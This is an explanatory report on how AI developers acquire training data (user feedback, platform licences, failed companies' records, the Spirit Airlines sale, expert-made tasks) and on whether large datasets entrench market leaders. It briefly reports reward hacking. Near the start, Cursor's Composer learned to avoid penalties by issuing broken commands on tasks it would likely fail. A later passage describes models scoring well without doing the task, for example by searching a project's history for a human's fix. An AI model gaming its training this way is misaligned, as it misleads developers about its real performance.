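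The resulting model mostly learned from users' clicks when not to make a suggestion. It made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions stayed almost the same.

Cursor also trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' reactions, and can release a new version every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often and that dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent. Because the engineers had been discarding examples that contained an invalid command, Composer also learned to avoid penalties by issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail.

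A user's reaction applies only to the answer they saw, so it doesn't provide an example of a better one. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, tested a way to address this with simulated users who judged each task once. The agent retried the task in saved copies of the workspace and scored its new attempts using the user's verdict as a reference. Small models improved more this way than with the other methods tested. A developer with spare computing power can therefore improve a model more with each piece of feedback.

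### Recordings of computer work

A recording of someone at a computer pairs what was on the screen with what the person did next. A model can learn to predict the action much as it learned to predict the next word. But a recording covers only one route through the task, so it doesn't show what would happen if the model clicked something else.

*AI 数据公司凶猛* (黄 and 王, 2026), an article on China's data industry, describes vendors that build simulated workplaces by buying the emails, chats and business records of failed companies and recreating the software around them. Sending an email in the simulation changes the mailbox, and everything resets before the model's next attempt. The records make the exercise realistic because they include clashing appointments and half-explained requests that few people would publish.

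Personal records do not explain why an employee chose one option over another, so vendors hire experts to supply the missing reasoning and write the scoring criteria, sometimes over a hundred for one task. The records provide the setting, but much of what the agent learns comes from those experts and from its own attempts.

### Personal histories without retraining

A chatbot can also use someone's history without being trained on it. Software stores notes from earlier conversations and adds the relevant ones to the prompt, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. King and colleagues found that Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all offered this kind of personalisation in 2025, and that OpenAI and Microsoft switched it on by default.

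People want different things from a model, so learning their individual preferences can help a lot. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, Jin and colleagues found that half preferred expansive answers and 36 per cent concise ones. When they added a summary of each user's preferences to the prompt, the personalisation score rose from 54.6 to 62.5 for the model they had trained on users' feedback, but only from 38.2 to 39.8 for the original model, which had not been trained to use such summaries. Both models became slightly worse at following instructions.

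A history used this way improves answers for one person. A competitor that obtained it would gain little unless that person became its customer.

### Who trains on users' data, and on what terms

All six developers that King and colleagues studied appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. The table shows five of them as of May 2025, except that Anthropic's row reflects its later change. (The sixth is Amazon, whose written policies did not mention AI training.)

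| Developer | Opt-out | How long it keeps chats | Data from its other products |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | Unclear | 18 months by default, three years if a person has reviewed them | Yes |
| Meta | No clear route | Indefinitely | Posts, photos and captions, but not private messages |
| OpenAI | Yes | Indefinitely | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | For a limited time | Bing, MSN and responses to ads |
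| Anthropic | Yes | Five years, or 30 days for users who opt out | Not specified |

Google's opt-out is "unclear" because King and colleagues list one in their table but write elsewhere that they found no clear way to reach it. They also found that every developer seemed to keep some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations and quality checks.

Anthropic used to train only on conversations from users who had opted in. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), dated 28 August, asked existing users to decide by 8 October whether to allow training. But the setting is on unless the user switches it off, as the law firm Goldfarb points out in *Updates to Anthropic's Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). The change covers the Free, Pro and Max plans, including coding sessions, and applies only to new or resumed conversations. Business, government and education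 customers are exempt, as are developers who use Claude through its API. Anthropic does not use deleted conversations in future training and does not sell users' data to third parties.

In 2024, xAI's sister platform X switched on a setting that let xAI train on users' posts and their conversations with Grok. Users who objected had to turn the setting off. King and colleagues did not study xAI.

### Memorised details

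Pretraining rewards exact prediction, and a model can predict someone's phone number only by memorising it. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got OpenAI's GPT-2 to reproduce names, phone numbers and email addresses from its training text, including some that had appeared in only one document. GPT-2 was trained on public web pages, but chats hold more sensitive material, since people ask about their illnesses, debts and marriages.

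Developers try to remove personal details before training or to stop models from repeating them. Microsoft strips names, addresses and phone numbers from chats. Meta filters identifiers out of conversations with its chat characters before its annotators or models see them. Anthropic trains Claude not to disclose personal data from its training text. But the circumstances described in a chat can be enough to identify someone. King and colleagues cite reporters who identified at least one person from transcripts that Meta's contract workers had reviewed.

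### What one person's record is worth

Users gave one heart per thousand answers, so Meta needed roughly 100 million answers to collect the 100,000 hearts in its training set. Variety matters as well as volume. Jin and colleagues built two training sets of equal size, one from 1,268 people and one from just 10, and the set from more people produced the better model. One person's chats therefore add so little to a general model that opting out has almost no effect on it. A default setting matters far more because it affects millions of people at once. The modest gains in these experiments are a reason for some doubt that all this data makes market leaders impossible to catch.

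A single record is worth much more to an advertiser than to a model developer, because a data broker's profile helps a company guess what a particular person will buy. Most of that value is lost if the record cannot be linked to a person or device. A model, however, learns from the correction a user makes to a program, so removing the user's name does not make the example less useful.

Recommendation systems learn from users' behaviour. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a video recommender that was trained on viewers' reactions and increased watch time by 0.61 per cent in a live test. Data on who watches what is valuable to a video app but would not help a chatbot debug a program. Some personal data has wider uses. Search logs show both what a person might buy and which page answered a question, and hospital records can train specialised medical models.

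Data brokers mostly sell data that is useful for advertising. A ban on selling it would protect people's privacy but would have little effect on general models, which learn more from the chat logs and coding sessions that the largest developers collect directly.

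## How AI companies buy data, and what it costs

AI companies buy data from platforms and publishers, from businesses that have closed, and from data vendors that make it to order. Intermediaries also approach healthy companies and offer to sell internal files on their behalf. Most contracts are secret, so the known prices come mainly from court filings, interviews and press reports. They range from about $150 for a record of one person's actions in an app to tens of millions of dollars a year for a large platform's posts.

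### Licences from platforms and publishers

Reddit's continuing licence with Google is the usual price benchmark. PPC Land (2026), a site that covers digital marketing, reports that the licence is worth roughly $60 million a year and that Reddit has recorded $36 million in licensing revenue in a single quarter. Reddit's posts contain whatever users revealed about themselves, usually under a pseudonym.

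Publishers start licensing talks from what their material costs to produce. The New York Times's chief executive has named the newspaper's journalism budget as a floor. That budget is close to $2 billion a year, more than 30 times what Google pays Reddit.

A continuing licence also solves a problem for the seller. If a company buys a dataset outright, the seller can sell another copy to the company's competitor the next day at almost no cost. The buyer knows this and offers less. Liu, Ma and Veldkamp, in *Data Sales and Data Dilution*, model a market in which a firm profits from data only when its competitor lacks it. The value of a copy in each period is then

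π = x(a − bn)

Here x is the quality of the data, n is the number of firms that have it, and a and b are constants. When half the firms have the data, a copy is worth half as much as it would be to a sole owner. The seller would earn most by stopping there, but once those buyers have paid, it gains by selling to the rest. A contract cannot easily prevent this, because the seller can rename the dataset, add a little noise and sell practically the same information. Subscriptions work better because customers can stop paying if the data loses its value, which gives the seller a reason to limit sales.

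Liu and colleagues checked the model against more than 3,600 products on Datarade, an online marketplace for business data. Sellers offered over 90 per cent of the products by subscription or usage-based payment and 46 per cent for a one-time fee, with many offering both. Younger firms with less funding were more likely to use one-time fees, which bring in cash sooner. AI data seems to follow the same pattern, since Reddit rents out its posts while companies that are closing down often sell their records outright.

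### The records of failed start-ups

Developers want AI agents that can do office work, but the public web contains little about how people do it. A company's internal records can show a job from beginning to end. 财联社's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), a Chinese news agency's report on the sale of failed companies' chat records, gives the example of an employee who cannot log in to a website. A support ticket records the complaint, engineers discuss the cause on Slack (a workplace chat program), an email gives the solution, and the code archive contains the repair.

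SimpleClosure, an American company that helps start-ups shut down, has sold such records since April 2026. A founder fills in a form or connects the company's code archive, and SimpleClosure assesses what it could sell. According to SimpleClosure's *For data asset buyers*, an AI company describes what it needs, receives a list of suitable datasets and inspects samples, such as the skeleton of a program. It then approves a dataset or asks for others. SimpleClosure says it removes names, addresses, phone numbers and passwords before any data leaves its platform.

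Buyers also check that the start-up has the right to sell. SimpleClosure's *How to Sell Your Startup's Assets Before You Close* tells founders to have ready the agreements assigning employees' work to the company, evidence that it handled data lawfully, and approval from its board and sometimes its shareholders.

Most of these sales are small. One founder, Keelan Miskell, received about $25,000 for his crypto start-up's code and expected around $15,000 more for its documents, designs and messages, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). SimpleClosure had handled more than 150 deals by October and expected them to return over $10 million to start-ups by year-end, so the average is in the tens of thousands of dollars. Cielo24, a transcription company that had operated for more than a decade, got a mid-six-figure sum.

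Mercor, a data vendor that supplies OpenAI and Anthropic, approaches start-ups directly to buy their data. In late June 2026 the start-up Warmly announced that the software company HubSpot would acquire it. Eight days later, 财联社 reports, Mercor offered Warmly's chief executive up to $300,000 for the company's chats, code records, files and meeting transcripts. He refused, and turned down similar approaches from other data companies.

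The price depends on what the records contain as well as how many there are. Nick Heiner, who leads work on reinforcement-learning environments at the vendor Surge AI, told MIT Technology Review that one firm's Slack archive can be worth more than all of another's chats, emails and calendars if its conversations are varied and detailed. The Chinese vendor Humanlaya looks for failed companies that had about 100 employees at their peak, according to 黄 and 王. No company has published a test comparing models trained on real workplace records with models trained on alternatives, so outsiders cannot tell whether these prices are sensible.

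### How Google bought an airline's records

The largest sale of this kind was by Spirit Airlines, and its terms are public because it went through a bankruptcy court. Spirit entered bankruptcy in August 2025 and shut down in May 2026. On 18 June Google signed a confidentiality agreement with Spirit, as bidders usually do before inspecting what is for sale. PPC Land reports, based on the filings, that Google won the auction on 14 August with a bid of $10 million. Mercor was the backup bidder at $7.5 million.

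For that price, Google was to get 100 million emails, 500 million Microsoft Teams chat records, and about 30 million lines of code with their full edit history. The list also included maintenance logs, contracts and their drafts, board presentations, and the records of 175,658 employees, some dating from 1986. The price is less than two cents per email or chat record, even if the other data is counted as free.

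The sale excluded Spirit's customer profiles, loyalty accounts and recorded customer calls. Spirit kept the right to sell its customer list, including each traveller's annual spending, to hotel and travel companies. Those buyers want to know who the customers are, whereas an AI developer can learn from how the airline ran. Privacy law probably influenced the split too, since it makes customer profiles harder to sell.

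Under the contract, Spirit would first send its files to a contractor acceptable to Google, which would remove or alter anything that identified a consumer, at Google's expense. Google would then receive the emails inside Microsoft's system, the databases as ordinary data files and the code as complete archives. Google accepted the records "as is", with no promise that they were accurate or complete, so it had to check them before buying.

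Under the terms of the purchase, Spirit could not sell the records to anyone else, but Google could pass them to third parties that agreed to keep them de-identified.

### What happens to employees' details

Removing names from a company's records while keeping the records useful is difficult. An employee might appear in a hiring discussion, a payroll file and eight years of messages, under a full name, a nickname and a staff number. The contractor has to replace all of these with the same invented identity, or a model could not tell who did what. Benami (2026), in *Who should de-identify company data before it's sold to an AI lab*, compares software that finds 97 per cent of personal details with software that finds 92 per cent. In an archive with 100 million such details, the first would miss 3 million and the second 8 million.

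The links between records also make people easier to identify. Somebody who knows when a pilot joined, which base she flew from and when she left may be able to find her under her invented name. Benami argues that an independent company should do the work, because sellers often lack the tools, and intermediaries make money by closing deals quickly. He acknowledges that he helps run a company that sells this service, but the conflict of interest he describes is real.

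Earlier disputes over selling data in bankruptcy concerned customer records. When the online shop Toysmart tried to sell its customer list in 2000, the US Federal Trade Commission sued, and a Disney subsidiary eventually paid $50,000 for the list on condition that it be destroyed. In 2015, RadioShack's settlement allowed the company to transfer some recent email addresses and limited transaction data, while about 50 million customer files were destroyed.

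At Spirit, the main objection came from the workers. The contract's de-identification clause referred to consumers, and PPC Land pointed out that employees using a company mailbox are not consumers. The flight attendants' union told the court that the protections did not adequately cover sensitive information (Hong, 2026, *‘Adding insult to injury’*). Criticism also came from 121 members of Congress.

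Google then accepted stricter terms that excluded medical data, drug and alcohol test results, safety and disciplinary records, and identity documents. It also promised not to re-identify anyone and accepted a review by an independent assessor chosen with the union. *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the union withdrew its objection on 9 November and the judge approved the sale on 17 November. The workers gained these protections because they had a union and the sale needed a judge's approval, whereas a start-up's former employees may never learn that their messages were sold.

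### Brokers that approach working companies

Intermediaries now offer similar deals to businesses that are not closing. Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026) summarises sales pitches that WIRED examined in November. The senders offered one-time fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million for documents, emails, Slack messages, support tickets and sometimes call transcripts. WIRED calls the senders data brokers, but unlike traditional brokers such as Acxiom, they trade in companies' files.

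People trying to persuade companies to sell their data said that AI laboratories had spent more than $45 billion on private data. That figure is hard to reconcile with reports, cited by Benami, that each leading laboratory spends around $1 billion a year on data made by people. At that rate, $45 billion would require dozens of such laboratories or many years of spending.

Protege helps companies judge whether they can sell their internal data. It handled at least $100 million of data deals from January to mid-August 2026, up from about $30 million in the same period of 2025, according to 财联社.

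### Tasks and simulated workplaces made to order

A data vendor's work often begins with a task that a model does badly. Suppose an AI company finds that its agent makes mistakes when processing invoices. It asks a vendor for a simulated accounts department, a few hundred practice tasks and a program that scores each attempt. The vendor recruits people who know the work. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Mercor has a network of more than 300,000 experts and chooses among them by work history, academic citations and other evidence. For an order of Python code, it might recruit contributors to public Python projects.

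The experts write the tasks and scoring rules while engineers build the software. The vendor usually delivers these as a package with everything needed to run the tasks. After training its model, the laboratory looks for remaining weaknesses and often orders more tasks.

Barber and Denain collected prices from 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI around the start of 2026. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, though an especially complex programming task occasionally costs $20,000. The often-repeated price of $300,000 for a simulated workplace comes from one interviewee, who was describing a high-quality replica of Slack. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports that simpler replicas of websites cost about $20,000 each and that OpenAI bought hundreds of them. OpenAI can reuse them to train later models without paying again.

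Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as a shared one. Suppose a Slack replica costs $300,000 and its 300 tasks cost $1,000 each. The shared price would be $600,000, and the exclusive price would be $2.4 million to $3 million. A vendor that grants exclusivity has to recover what other customers would have paid, so the premium suggests that it could otherwise expect to sell the same environment about four or five times. Some customers may also pay extra to keep a useful environment from competitors.

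Laboratories check these products carefully because a bad one can make a model worse. They look for ways a model could score well without doing the task, such as searching a programming project's history for the fix that a human later made. Tasks must also be neither too easy nor too hard, because training works by comparing successful and unsuccessful attempts, and a model learns nothing from a task it always passes or always fails. Several of the people interviewed wanted a model to succeed at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time. One suggested retiring a task once the success rate reached about 70 per cent.

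Training on a task can cost more than buying it. Barber and Denain cite an estimate from the vendor Mechanize that a laboratory spends about $2,400 on computing power per task. At that rate, computing power for the 300 tasks in the example would cost $720,000, so buyers would often rather pay more for a good task than waste computing power on a cheap one.

Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 per cent more than a year earlier, and about 91 per cent of it came from companies that build general-purpose AI models. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) reports these figures from a financial document obtained by The Information. Around two thirds of the revenue goes to the experts, so Mercor is mostly selling their time. Dagher cites an industry count that gives four American companies more than 75 per cent of the market.

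### Recorded user actions in China

Chinese developers also buy records of what people do in apps. In November 2026, 黄 and 王 cited several people familiar with the industry who put the price of a record of a user's actions at 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440). At those prices, 10,000 records would cost $1.5 million to $4.4 million. A recording of a complete piece of work can sell for around 10,000 yuan ($1,500). A founder of a profitable app told them that a contact at the AI company DeepSeek had advised him to sell data instead of making products.

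A vendor can rarely sell the same material to a customer twice, because a developer that buys 100,000 examples may turn them into 300,000 by rewriting them. The vendor then has to find something new to sell, such as data on another branch of law. Buyers have also become stricter. They train models with and without a batch of data to measure what it adds, and they blacklist suppliers whose data is very poor.

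### How much of the data is personal

No one has measured how much of the data that leading developers buy is personal and how much is made to order. Judging by the disclosed sums, most of the money probably goes to made-to-order data. Mercor alone received about $560 million from AI model companies in six months, more than five times the minimum value of all the deals Protege handled in a slightly longer period. The comparison is rough because Mercor also buys company records and many licensing deals are secret.

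The answer could be reversed if purchases are measured by number of items instead of spending. For $10 million, a developer could buy 10,000 expert tasks at $1,000 each, or the 600 million emails and chat records in the Spirit archive. Neither measure shows which purchase improves a model more.

| Purchase | Price | Would a ban on selling personal data cover it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit's posts, licensed to Google | About $60 million a year | Probably, if the ban includes licences and public posts |
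| Spirit Airlines' records, 2026 | $10 million | Depends on how the law treats de-identified data |
| One start-up's code and workspace data, 2026 | About $40,000 | The code mostly not; the messages perhaps |
| One recorded set of user actions in China, 2026 | 1,000–3,000 yuan | Yes, if the user is identifiable |
| Replica of Slack, early 2026 | About $300,000 | No, if its contents are invented |
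| One expert-made task, early 2026 | $200–$2,000 | Usually not |

It is especially unclear whether de-identified data counts as personal data. Spirit's contract excludes personal data from the sale, except data that a contractor has de-identified. The contract uses a Californian standard for de-identification and, for health records, a federal one. European regulators adopted a stricter test in July 2026, under which data is not anonymous if someone could use it to draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual. The same archive might therefore count as personal data in Europe but not in California.

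The two kinds of data also end up in the same product. Surge AI buys real companies' records to build simulated workplaces, so the environment it sells may contain both former employees' conversations and tasks written by experts. If a law stopped vendors from using such conversations, they could pay people to invent similar ones. According to Dagher, Mercor has already done this kind of work for a set of tests, having 256 professionals each spend five to ten days constructing imaginary firms with internal files. That took 1,280 to 2,560 days of expert work, so invented records are likely to cost far more than a failed company's old emails.

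## Whether large datasets keep rivals out

Developers can buy posts, company records and practice tasks, but the companies with the largest collections of search logs and chat histories do not sell them, and use them to improve their own products. If better products attract more users, who supply more data, the leader may get so far ahead that nobody can catch up. Economists have worked out in detail when this data feedback loop should have that effect, but they have measured it less often, and mostly in online retail and search.

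### How the loop can tip a market

A market tips when one firm's lead grows until it serves nearly everyone. Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, model two firms that take turns improving a free product paid for by advertising, such as a search engine. Customers prefer the better product, so firm 1's market share depends on the gap in quality:

D = (1 + Δ)/2

Δ is firm 1's quality minus firm 2's. At Δ = 0 the firms split the market evenly, and at Δ = 1 firm 1 has every customer. User data enters the model through the cost of improvement. To raise its quality by x, a firm that had a market share of D in the previous round pays

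c = γx²/2 + αx(1 − D)

The first term is the same for both firms, and γ sets how quickly costs rise with the size of the improvement. The second term is the penalty for having few users, and α sets how much user data matters. Suppose γ = 1, α = 0.5 and both firms want to improve by 0.2. A firm with 60 per cent of the market pays 0.06, while a firm with 40 per cent pays 0.08, a third more.

The leader therefore tends to improve more, which widens the gap and makes its next improvement cheaper. Prüfer and Schottmüller prove that in a long enough contest, one firm captures the whole market from almost any starting gap. With the numbers above, fewer than 11 per cent of the possible starting gaps allow both firms to keep part of the market for 20 rounds, and fewer than 1.2 per cent allow it for 40.

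Once the market has tipped, neither firm has much reason to innovate. The loser knows that the leader can match any improvement at lower cost, and the leader knows that the loser has given up. Hiring the leader's engineers does not help the loser, because the leader keeps the data. The leader can also enter a second market where the same data is useful, and that market may tip too.

These results depend on the assumptions that quality has no upper limit and that each firm's data is exclusive. If quality had a limit, the follower would catch up as the leader approached it. Both firms would face the same costs if they shared their data.

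### When a firm with less data can win

Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, let firms set prices and learn at different speeds. A product is worth s + f(N) to a customer. Here s is the product's value without any learning from customers, N is the amount of customer data the firm has gathered, and f(N) is the value that data adds. The incumbent's data advantage depends on the future as well as the present. For each firm, the value of learning is

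A = (1 − δ)[f(N) + δf(N+1) + δ²f(N+2) + …]

This is an average of what the data would add in every period from now on if the firm won all the customers. The number δ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the next period counts relative to this one. An entrant wins if its advantage in s is at least as large as the incumbent's advantage in A.

Suppose data can add at most 10 to a product's value, the incumbent has already reached that limit, the entrant has no data, and δ = 0.9. If the entrant could learn everything in two equal steps, its A would be 8.55, and it would win with a product 1.45 better in other respects. If learning took 20 equal steps, its product would have to be 6.05 better. Either way, the entrant can win despite being 10 behind on data today, because it can sell below cost while it learns and earn the money back later.

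If every product had to be free, the entrant could not undercut the incumbent and would need the full advantage of 10. This matters for chatbots because many people use them for free. But a developer can still subsidise users in other ways, such as by giving them a model that costs more to run.

Both models usually end with one dominant firm, but they differ in whether data determines which firm that is. In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, the firm with an early lead almost always becomes dominant, whereas in Hagiu and Wright's, a newcomer with a better algorithm can overtake the leader.

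Which model fits better depends on the product. Hagiu and Wright, in *Is knowledge power?*, give the example of smart thermostats, which need little data to learn when someone likes the heating on. Nest made the first one and now faces strong competition. Driving systems, by contrast, keep benefiting from more data because they have to cope with rare events such as dust storms. People will not trust their lives to a car that is less than 99.99 per cent accurate, and getting there from 90 per cent takes vast amounts of driving.

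Even a huge archive may lack the data needed to train a particular product. The founder of x.ai, a scheduling start-up unrelated to Elon Musk's xAI, said in 2015 that Google's email and calendar records were useless for training a competing product because they contained no examples of a person and a software agent arranging a meeting. The lack of such examples helps explain why AI companies now pay vendors for practice tasks.

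Competitors can also copy improvements they can see. This is unusually easy with chatbots because anyone who can question a model can train another model on its answers, a technique called distillation. Leading developers restrict distillation in their terms of use, but some of what they learn from their users still reaches competitors.

What a firm learns from one customer sometimes helps it serve others. A traffic map improves for every driver as more people use it. A thermostat's record of one household helps only that household, so it makes the customer less likely to switch but does not attract new ones. Hagiu and Wright find that firms are best protected when they learn in both ways. Chatbots do, since they remember individual users' preferences and also learn from corrections that apply to everyone. Just under half of the feedback in the real conversations described earlier applied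 to everyone. Even so, in *Data-enabled learning*, they consider such effects usually weaker than ordinary network effects, where people join a service because other people are on it.

### Measurements in retail and search

Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, used Amazon's sales records to test whether more data made its forecasts more accurate. They looked separately at the number of products, N, and the number of time periods for which each product had been on sale, T. In theory, the relative error should shrink in proportion to

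1/√N + 1/√T

Increasing T from 25 to 100 periods would halve the second term, and halving it again would take another 300. In practice, longer sales histories made forecasts more accurate, but adding products made almost no difference. A small shop could therefore forecast its sales about as well as a large one with an equally long history. But a new shop would have to wait to build up a history or find someone willing to sell it one.

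Dataset size matters more in search. Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, compared a small search engine with Google. The small engine's results were about as good for some types of query. The overall difference came from rare queries, which made up 74 per cent of the traffic in their data. They then varied the amount of data given to the small engine while keeping its algorithm fixed. Its results improved when it had more data about rare queries, so better engineering cannot explain the gain. A small engine sees common queries often enough to learn which pages people choose, but only a very large one sees many examples of a rare query.

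An earlier study by Chiou and Tucker seemed to contradict this, finding that search engines lost no accuracy when they kept their logs for less time. Prüfer and Schottmüller reply that Yahoo's change of policy made old records anonymous without reducing the total amount of click data. If so, the study shows that search engines can do without users' identities, but doesn't show that they would be as accurate with less data. Schaefer and colleagues, whom Hagiu and Wright cite, found that more data on past searches improved results and that personalised information was particularly valuable.

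None of these studies measured whether customers changed supplier. A fair test for chatbots would keep the model and computing power fixed, vary only the amount of user data, and measure whether people left a competitor for the improved version. The live experiments at Meta and Cursor covered only the first part of this test, because they did not follow other companies' customers. The argument that data protects the leading chatbots therefore rests partly on an analogy with search.

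### The argument that data is a structural barrier

Marty and Warin argue that the analogy is good. ChatGPT quickly reached 100 million users, and OpenAI could use their reactions to improve its model. Smaller competitors had nothing comparable. Google's search engine improved in the same way over decades. *Contested Ground* (2025), a paper from the consultancy CRA, adds that in earlier digital markets such feedback loops could protect an incumbent even from a better product.

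Newcomers also face costs that established developers avoided. Developers that trained on posts from Reddit, Stack Exchange and Twitter before those platforms restricted access have already benefited from them, and a platform that owns its posts never has to pay for them. Marty and Warin compare such data to what competition lawyers call an essential facility, something a business must be able to use to compete, such as a port. They prefer the term "quasi-essential" because a competitor can operate without the data but will have a less attractive product.

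Radsch objects to judging each dataset or product separately. She argues that a large platform's power comes from combining the data its users produce, the data it licenses or scrapes, and the data its own models generate. The platform also decides who else may use its data, and each product it launches produces more. A competitor might find a substitute for any one source without being able to replace the whole combination. A start-up can license Reddit's posts, for example, and still lack a hold on search, video, maps and email together. Her argument resembles Prüfer and Schottmüller's account of a leader entering a second market, and it is the most convincing part of the structural case.

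However, Marty and Warin overstate the returns to scale. They write that ten times as much data or computing power can bring a disproportionate improvement, but the scaling laws show diminishing returns for pretraining text. Rare requests may be an exception, as they are in search, but Marty and Warin offer no measurement for chatbots.

### The argument that rivals can get what they need

Abbott and Marar, in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, treat data as an ordinary cost of doing business. They work at the Mercatus Center, which generally favours free markets. They argue that a newcomer can raise money and then buy, license or scrape data, or start from an open model or an open dataset such as Common Crawl, which covers 50 billion web pages. They also argue that having the right data matters more than having a lot of it. For example, they expect a face-recognition system for a large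 American city to work better with 100,000 varied faces than with a million faces of one sex or race.

Abbott and Marar also point out that people don't choose a chatbot because their friends use it, as they might a social network. They add that developers have higher running costs than many platforms because they must keep testing and updating their models. Marty and Warin assume instead that a trained model is cheap to deploy widely, which would favour the largest firm. Abbott and Marar are probably closer to the truth about costs, because a chatbot uses expensive chips for every answer.

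There is some historical evidence that large datasets don't keep rivals out. Google overtook Yahoo despite starting with far fewer users and much less data, and TikTok grew despite Instagram's large head start. By November 2024, 17 laboratories had produced models better than the original GPT-4, which had led the field the year before. Abbott (2026), in *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance*, cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that on some benchmarks the gap between the best closed models and the best open ones shrank from 8.04 per cent in January 2024 to 1.70 per cent in February 2025. He argues that if data gave incumbents a decisive advantage, the gap should have grown or at least stayed the same.

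This evidence is weaker than it looks. Some of the best-known open models of that period came from Meta, which has more personal data than almost any other company, so their progress does not show that a developer without such data can keep up. Passing GPT-4 a year and a half after its release is also easier than matching the newest model.

Not every newcomer can afford the data on sale, either. By March 2024, Anthropic had raised $5 billion and the French developer Mistral $553 million. Google pays Reddit about $60 million a year for a licence. One year at that price would have cost just over 1 per cent of the money Anthropic had raised, but almost 11 per cent of Mistral's.

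Abbott and Marar's own figures for chatbot use show a concentrated market. In December 2025 ChatGPT had 61.3 per cent, Google's Gemini 14.6 per cent and Microsoft's Copilot 12.6 per cent. The standard measure of concentration is the sum of the squared market shares, which is about 4,130 for these three alone. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. But data may not be the cause. ChatGPT arrived first and became widely known, and people can easily use several chatbots at once.

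Part of the dispute is about what "barrier" means. Abbott and Marar count a cost of entry as a barrier only if government intervention would leave consumers better off. The International Center for Law and Economics, a research centre sceptical of antitrust intervention, objects to calling data a barrier because firms use it to improve their products or lower their prices, and by that reasoning every improvement by an established firm would be a barrier too. This works as an argument against treating size alone as a problem, but it does not address the narrower complaint that a competitor may be unable to make the same improvement because only one firm has the records.

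Data can also help a firm without helping its customers. In PYMNTS's *Economists Challenge the ‘Data Equals Power’ Narrative*, the economist Alexandre de Cornière points out that companies can use data to charge some people more. ICLE's objection does not cover that use.

### Who has the data and who has the best models

As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If building the best models required large stores of personal data, the companies that had the most when they began competing on chatbots should now have the strongest models.

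| Company | Personal data before its first popular chatbot | One of the three leaders? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | Search logs, YouTube, email, maps | Yes |
| Meta | Billions of posts and images | No |
| Microsoft | Bing searches, LinkedIn profiles, GitHub accounts | No |
| Amazon | Product searches, purchases, reviews | No |
| xAI | Posts on X, through its sister company | No |
| OpenAI | Very little | Yes |
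| Anthropic | Very little | Yes |

Only one of the five companies that started with large stores of personal data is among the three leaders, and the other two leaders started with almost none. This is good evidence against the strong claim that a developer needs an existing store of personal data to become a leader.

The table is poor evidence that users' data does not help. It leaves out the many start-ups that had no such data and never came close to leading. Aleph Alpha had raised more money than Mistral by March 2024, and neither is among the three leaders now. Google might have fallen behind without its search logs, and Meta might have done even worse without its users' posts. The seven companies also differ in money, management and staff, so nobody can separate the effect of data from everything else.

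A company may also hold data that it doesn't use or that would help little with a particular task. Meta leaves private messages out of its training data, and Amazon's shopping records would teach a model little about writing software. Model rankings mostly measure general ability, so they would miss an advantage in remembering each customer's preferences or in selling advertisements.

OpenAI now has more than a billion users, and its chat logs are among the most useful personal data any developer holds. OpenAI and Anthropic got to the front without such records, but this does not show that a newcomer could do the same now that the leaders have them. Schrepel and Pentland (2025), in *Competition between AI foundation models*, describe competition between developers of general-purpose models as strong, but warn that a few companies could still freeze the market.

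### Computing power, talent and distribution

OpenAI and Anthropic both became leading AI developers with help from large technology companies. Microsoft had invested nearly $14 billion in OpenAI by the end of 2024, and Amazon gave Anthropic billions of dollars along with access to its chips and data centres, according to Abbott and Marar. Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, sees this as an efficient division of labour in which platforms supply money and computing power and independent developers build the models. Marty and Warin accept that this may be so, since the deals generally do not bind the start-up to one platform. But they suggest that a partnership can give a platform much the same control as a takeover while avoiding a merger review.

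Computing power looks harder to do without than an existing store of personal data. No developer has built a leading model without enormous amounts of computing power, and most newcomers have to rent it from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which sell competing AI products. The Chinese company DeepSeek needed less computing power than its competitors for the model it released in January 2025. Marty and Warin argue that such efficiency narrows the gap but does not remove the advantage of scale.

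Computing power is concentrated among countries as well as companies. Marty and Warin cite a survey that found 132 major AI computing clusters worldwide, 26 of them in the United States and 22 in China. Only 24 countries could train a full-scale model.

Talent moves more easily than computing power or data. In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, a competitor gains little by hiring the leader's engineers because they cannot bring the user data with them. Anthropic's history does not fit that model well. Former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and within a few years its models were competing with OpenAI's. The founders' knowledge of how to train a model was evidently very valuable even without chat logs. Such knowledge may matter less once user feedback becomes a larger part of training, but by late 2026 it had helped at least one newcomer become a leading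 developer.

Distribution, meaning a company's existing routes to customers, is the hardest advantage to separate from data. After ChatGPT appeared, Google and Microsoft added AI answers to their search engines. Google's search engine has about two billion users, so the company could offer them a new AI product immediately, before it had any data on how they used it. Their use then generates data that improves the product. If Google gains customers this way, its market share will look like proof of a data feedback loop, even if most people used the product simply because it was in the search engine they already had.

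## Laws and bills that restrict the sale of personal data

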